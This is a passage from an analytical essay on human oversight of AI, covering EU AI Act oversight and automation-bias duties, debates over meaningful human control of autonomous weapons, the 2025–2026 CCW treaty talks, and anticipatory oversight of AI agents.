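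The quality management standard drew 1,288 comments in an enquiry that closed in January 2026, and it fell short of the required support from national members, as ETUC reported. It was still published by July, so a failed enquiry does not necessarily mean a long delay.

### Who answers for the reviewer's working day

Even an excellent standard would apply to a product that nobody has started using. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. The provider controls the design, interface and instructions, but psychologists have linked automation bias to workload, training, working conditions and how far reviewers must answer for their decisions, all of which the deployer controls.

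Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, but it remains free to organise its own resources. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to enable awareness of automation bias wherever they control its causes. That is a plausible reading of Articles 14 and 26 together, although Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

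The hiring firm does not need approval for its oversight arrangements before it starts using the system. Public bodies and a few other deployers must describe their oversight measures in a fundamental rights impact assessment and notify an authority of the results, but they do not need its approval either. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment when the system is substantially modified, so a later change in the firm's arrangements would not reopen the provider's assessment. For example, the firm could raise each reviewer's load from 20 files a day to 150 without modifying the system.

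The provider could close part of this gap through its instructions, because Article 14(3) allows it to specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the instructions could limit each reviewer to 20 files a day. Article 26 would oblige the deployer to meet this limit, which would give legal force to the operator assumption from assume-guarantee reasoning.

But the provider decides how strict to make the condition. A limit of 20 files makes the tool harder to sell, while a sentence telling reviewers to stay alert costs nothing and doesn't restrict customers. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty on automation bias as a simple matter of notification.

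Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale, so that it can evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including effective oversight. However, the deployer holds the evidence about reviewers, so the provider depends largely on what its customers share. An assessor can read the monitoring plan before the sale because it is part of the technical documentation, but no monitoring results exist yet.

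Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must publish guidance on this plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties of providers of Annex III systems begin. The template could matter as much as the standard. If it requires only accuracy and incident numbers, a provider could keep a complete monitoring file with no record of whether anyone catches the errors. Providers will have to get the share of errors that overseers miss from their customers if the template requires that figure.

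The amendment also relaxed the rules on staff knowledge. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not achieve any particular level. Article 26's stricter requirement that overseers be competent still applies.

### Proving that oversight failed

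An authority that suspects reviewers are approving whatever the tool produces must prove it, which Laux and Ruschemeier consider possible but difficult. They argue that a provider has not done enough by supplying a warning, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, a provider that never checks whether its measures work has not met this requirement, and evidence of automation bias can count against it.

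A single bad decision will rarely provide that evidence, because a reviewer can approve a wrong score for many reasons. Re-running the oversight process as an experiment would probably be too expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions, the information overseers received, and the timestamps on their decisions. This makes the Act's documentation and record-keeping duties more valuable than they appear in a checklist.

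The right answer may also be in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment tool whose provider promises that the selection rate for every group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably think the numbers are too small to mean much. Neither view settles the question, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios. An authority has to decide whether the result was unfair before it can show that the reviewer should have intervened or assess whether she was biased.

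### A floor and its price

Defenders of the Act's approach can accept nearly all of this. On their view, a conformity assessment sets a minimum standard. It can keep a tool with no working override, or with instructions nobody can follow, out of every workplace in the EU, and checking that once is far more efficient than having 500 customers discover it separately. It also establishes who is responsible for what. The provider signs a declaration, keeps the file, and faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if it has broken its obligations. Deployers face fines on the same scale for breaching Article 26. Without those duties, the employer and the software company could each blame the other.

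The charge of false comfort is about how other people interpret the assessment. The tool will carry the CE mark, and the hiring firm may tell applicants that its human oversight complies with European law. An applicant would naturally assume that somebody had checked whether the reviewers catch mistakes, when the provider may have checked only its own software and paperwork. Ben Green made much the same complaint about government oversight policies.

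If a standard rests on warnings, training material and a button, the presumption of conformity lets a provider that supplies them shift the burden of proof to the authority. The authority must then prove that oversight failed, which Laux and Ruschemeier show is hard to do. If the standard instead required a measured result, the authority could repeat the measurement. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a provider could justify in hindsight whatever it had done as the best possible option.

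Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already applies to how systems are used in practice. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even though a person has the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a firm could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. The hiring firm that allows one minute per candidate may well be an example.

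Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the benchmark rises as knowledge improves. They say the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. They doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost of this on every high-risk system, and suggest using a checklist verified by psychologists instead. Verification would improve the checklist, but the checklist would still not measure automation bias in any particular firm's reviewers.

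Bauer has more confidence in a financial guarantee. A provider could promise to pay its client if the human backup fails, and a provider that knew its backup was weak would hesitate to make that promise. The payment must be large enough to account for undiscovered failures. If a failure costs the client €10,000 and is discovered one time in four, the payment must be at least €40,000 to cover the loss on average. Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human backup as a reason to enforce one. The hiring tool would need an even larger payment because rejected candidates seldom reveal failures.

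## Whether approval before use can replace control during use

The AI Act requires an assessment before a system goes on sale and then relies on people to oversee it in use. Some weapons leave people only seconds to intervene. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for Technology and Society, that people should therefore make their decisions earlier. She called meaningful human control "ill-defined" and proposed "meaningful human certification" instead.

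### Certifying the target and the weapon

Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act on it. A pilot about to release a weapon must also fly to the release point, watch for enemy missiles and perhaps look for civilians, and stress makes people overlook information. She cites the Black Hawk shootdown as a case where people had control and made the wrong decision. In her view, the most meaningful human decision is which targets may be attacked and under what conditions, because analysts and lawyers can spend days or weeks on it.

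One proposal has two layers of certification. In the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate under the law of war and sets the conditions for attacking it. In the design layer, testers certify that the weapon can find and hit that kind of target. If the target moves or appears unexpectedly, the weapon must be shown to be significantly better than people in similar circumstances at identifying it, responding to events and obeying the rules of engagement. Manufacturers and the armed forces would bear the burden of proof, and US manufacturers would lose their protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

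Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. It can fly more than 1,000 miles, navigate by digital terrain maps and strike within metres of its aim point. A pilot is less accurate, gets tired and may be shot down. According to Cummings, such weapons go wrong only when a person picks the wrong target or enters the wrong data.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the mistake.

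Cummings replies that accountability is at least clear when the error occurs in the strategic layer. The case also supports her priorities, because a pilot's last look would probably not have exposed the wrong address, while a better check of the maps would have. But the planners had a stationary target and far more time than a pilot has, and they still approved the wrong building, an error that certifying the bomb would not have prevented.

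Cummings admitted in 2019 that engineers could not yet certify weapons for moving targets. Vision software often failed to recognise vehicles in the kinds of unusual positions that are common in war, such as a bus on its side. Engineers could not predict such errors and did not know how to test for them. Nobody had found a general way to show that an autonomous system would outperform people at a complex safety-critical task. She therefore wanted people to keep choosing moving targets for the time being, but opposed a permanent ban.

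### A form of control or a substitute for it

A commander who approves an attack on a building is exercising human control, and Cummings describes this choice as the most meaningful form of it. Testers who certify a missile's design give the commander evidence she needs about one component, but they do not decide on any attack.

The Delft account does not require anyone to steer the weapon in flight. Cummings imagines a future missile that detects a child in the last seconds before impact and diverts itself to a less harmful spot. If children arrived at a warehouse after a commander had approved the attack, such a missile would respond to a reason that the commander holds but can no longer act on. It might therefore satisfy the account's tracking condition better than a missile with a human operator.

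The missile could respond only to changes that its designers had anticipated and its sensors could detect. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire an hour after launch, a missile with no communications link would still strike the warehouse, however well it recognised children.

A test of average performance can also hide serious failures. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that a weapon could match or beat soldiers overall but do worse in some situations. They cite software that mistook school buses for ostriches, an error no soldier would make. The invented figures below show how a weapon with such failures could still pass on average.

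| | Share of attacks | Crews' error rate | Weapon's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 95% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Near hospitals | 5% | 3% | 14% |
| All attacks | 100% | 3% | 1% |

The weapon makes a third as many errors as the crews overall, but nearly five times as many as the crews do near hospitals. Testers who compared performance in similar circumstances, as Cummings requires, would discover this if they thought to test near hospitals separately.

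### When the facts change after approval

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes a civilian bus that an army uses to move soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore asks states, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would remove much of the risk that a target changes status, though civilians might still be near the target.

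The risk also grows with time. Suppose that in each hour there is a 2% chance of a change at the target that would make the attack unlawful. At about 550 miles an hour, a Tomahawk takes nearly two hours to fly 1,000 miles, so the chance of such a change before it arrives is about 4%. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the loitering munition, can search for radars for up to nine hours, which raises the chance to 17%. Limiting the weapon to one hour would reduce it to 2%.

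A final human check could reduce the risk further. If operators looked at the target shortly before impact and noticed half of the changes, the 4% would fall to 2%. Cummings is right that people make poor decisions in those last moments, but even a poor check removes some errors, as long as planners do not become less careful because they expect it. Operators may have no time for a check when the target is an incoming rocket.

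### Control over each attack

The Dutch government has taken a position close to Cummings's, that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, accept this, within limits, for known targets that planners can map with reasonable certainty. They reject it for weapons that search for targets after launch, because the enemy may move a radar next to a school after the attack is planned.

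They argue that people must fill three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians. As an "accountability attractor", a person can face criminal charges if the attack breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", a person, not a machine, makes the decision to kill.

The second role is hard to fill when commanders only approve a mission in advance. A commander can predict what a weapon will do only if the battlefield resembles the one she had in mind. After an unlawful attack, she could plausibly say that she could not have foreseen the weapon's error. The programmers and the officials who approved the weapon could say that nobody can test it against every battlefield. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court might convict no one.

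Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want strict human control by default, with exceptions only where states agree on them internationally. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | How people and software share the task | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
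| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | Agreed exceptions, such as planned attacks where the person confirms that nothing has changed |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it | Agreed exceptions for defence against objects, such as incoming shells |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless limits on time and area are so tight that the operator has in effect chosen the targets |

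For planned attacks on fixed buildings, Amoroso and Tamburrini differ from Cummings mainly in requiring a person to confirm that nothing has changed. The two sides disagree much more about moving targets. Cummings argues that if a weapon proved better than people, commanders would have a duty to use it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require human approval, because without it no person decides to kill or can answer for the killing, however well the weapon tested. Better testing cannot resolve this disagreement, which is about whether a human decision matters for its own sake or only for its results.

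Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that supervisors of very fast weapons may have only the illusion of control, and that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override the machine. Requiring approval before each attack gives people more power, but a hurried operator may still approve whatever the software selects. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require that weapons can explain their choices and that operators are trained in the weapons' limits. An assessor can inspect both in advance, but neither guarantees that the operator will consider each attack carefully.

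The British Brimstone missile shows that approving a weapon may not be enough for a particular war. In one mode, Brimstone searches for targets by itself within an area the operator has marked. An earlier version had only this mode and was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missiles modified so that a person could select each target with a laser.

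### What a weapons review can decide

States already have a duty to examine weapons before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The campaign group Article 36 is named after this rule.

Reviewers can reject a weapon outright if it causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at military targets, or they can approve it with conditions. They might find, for example, that a loitering munition is lawful against warships on the open sea but not against vehicles in a city. The commander must then ensure that those conditions hold, just as the driver must satisfy the operator assumption in assume-guarantee reasoning.

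Reviewers cannot decide in advance whether a particular attack will be lawful, because that depends on who is near the target at the time and how much military advantage the commander expects. Article 36 also does not specifically require them to certify human control. They consider control only as far as the law requires it or the weapon's lawful use depends on it.

Each state also reviews its own weapons, so the result is closer to a declaration than a certificate. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that states may apply very different criteria and that a state may change its own. A US directive permitted autonomous targeting only in narrow cases but let senior officials override those limits. A weapon that failed a US review could therefore pass later without being modified. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that sharing good practice would solve this problem.

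A review covers the weapon as it was at the time, but software updates can change it afterwards. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), would have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets or what effects it has. States would still have to judge for themselves which updates are significant.

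### Deciding in advance for AI agents

The AI secretary that manages a research leader's correspondence poses a similar problem of timing. If it handles 30 messages an hour, or 720 a day, checking each one for a minute would take her 12 hours a day, and she would have no reason to use it. If she looks only at weekly totals, she may notice a harmful pattern too late.

This is why Baum and colleagues rely on written instructions, an approach they call "anticipatory" oversight. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning a task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. As machines do more on their own, monitoring becomes harder, so supervisors have more influence through planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

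Like Cummings, they move human judgement to a point where people have time to think, but they want this to complement intervention during use, not replace it. The agent must hand a message back to its owner when, for example, it is uncertain, the stakes are high or the situation is new. If 2% of messages met those conditions, she would have about 14 a day to consider, which is manageable. This depends on the agent or a separate monitor recognising such cases, and software that confidently mistakes a school bus for an ostrich will not flag its own error.

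The owner of an automated secretary can revise its instructions after a mistake, because they can apologise to a student and arrange another meeting. Mistaken missile strikes would kill people, so armed forces would have to do most of their revising of a weapon's instructions in exercises.

Baum and colleagues accept that their method could create an illusion of control if the owner keeps neat instructions and inspection records but never uses them to change what the agent does. They think their requirements would make this easier to detect but could not prevent it. They hold that nobody should deploy an agent for high-risk work if engineers cannot make it follow the instructions and leave a record its owner can check.

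They also hold that the owner must answer for harm within her area of responsibility even if she did everything right. She owes the affected people an explanation but does not necessarily deserve blame. This would not close the gap that worries Amoroso and Tamburrini, because a criminal court needs proof of intent or knowledge. The account also covers only one person supervising one or more agents, but Ekelhof showed that many people contribute to a military attack. It therefore gives only limited support for approving weapons in advance.

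### What the draft treaty texts require

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In the *Rolling text* of December 2025, they defined an autonomous weapon by a property of the machine, its ability to identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. They described control mainly as a duty on people. Human judgement and control "is needed" to make the use and effects of such weapons lawful, and states "should ensure" it through five measures.

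| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Where the requirement falls | What an inspector could check before use |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations | People | Who has authority and what training they have |
| Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting targets, duration, area and number of attacks | People and weapon together | Whether the limits work, and how the weapon behaves in tested settings |
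| The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without a person's intervention | Weapon | Whether the software prevents such changes |
| People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable itself | Mostly weapon | Whether the mechanism works, but not whether there will be time to use it |
| The weapon operates within a set perimeter and only against military objects | People and weapon together | Whether the weapon stays inside the perimeter, but not whether the perimeter suits the attack |

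The draft therefore treated control as both a property of the weapon and a duty on people, with more weight on the duty. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an earlier version from November 2024 banned the use of weapons that operate without appropriate human control and judgement. Article 36 (2025) welcomed this pairing of a duty with a prohibition. The December 2025 text no longer contained the ban, but it still prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

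In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to prohibit systems that inherently lack human control. Such a prohibition would let a weapons reviewer reject a design because it leaves no room for control. If states had only a duty to ensure control, the reviewer would have to find another legal fault in the design or trust commanders to supply the control.

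At their final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the experts argued about the timing of human control. The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the change because some people read the old phrase as requiring continuous control. Israel's delegate said people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Singapore's delegate opposed a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation, since an air-defence crew may have only seconds. Canada accepted control before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances.

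The ICRC's delegate said that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. This position allows advance approval, but only if it covers the circumstances of that attack, so a general certificate for the weapon would not be enough. The ICRC regards this requirement as existing law, so it would bind states whatever they later agree in a treaty. Bangladesh's delegate warned that allowing "indirect" control could reduce human involvement to a remote formality.

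The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, later told delegates that the report included a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures for exercising them, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

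### Two more years of talks

States then had to decide whether to turn the report into law. In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement. Experts will spend up to two more years developing an instrument, and states left open whether it will be legally binding.

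About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so any one of the convention's 128 member states can block the result. Some observers and former officers want states to consider a separate process, and Amoroso and Tamburrini had pointed to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a precedent.

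Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that human control is important for obeying the law of war, but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. If the instrument adopts that position, a state could treat approval before launch as sufficient control, and outside bodies would have no common standard for challenging that judgment.
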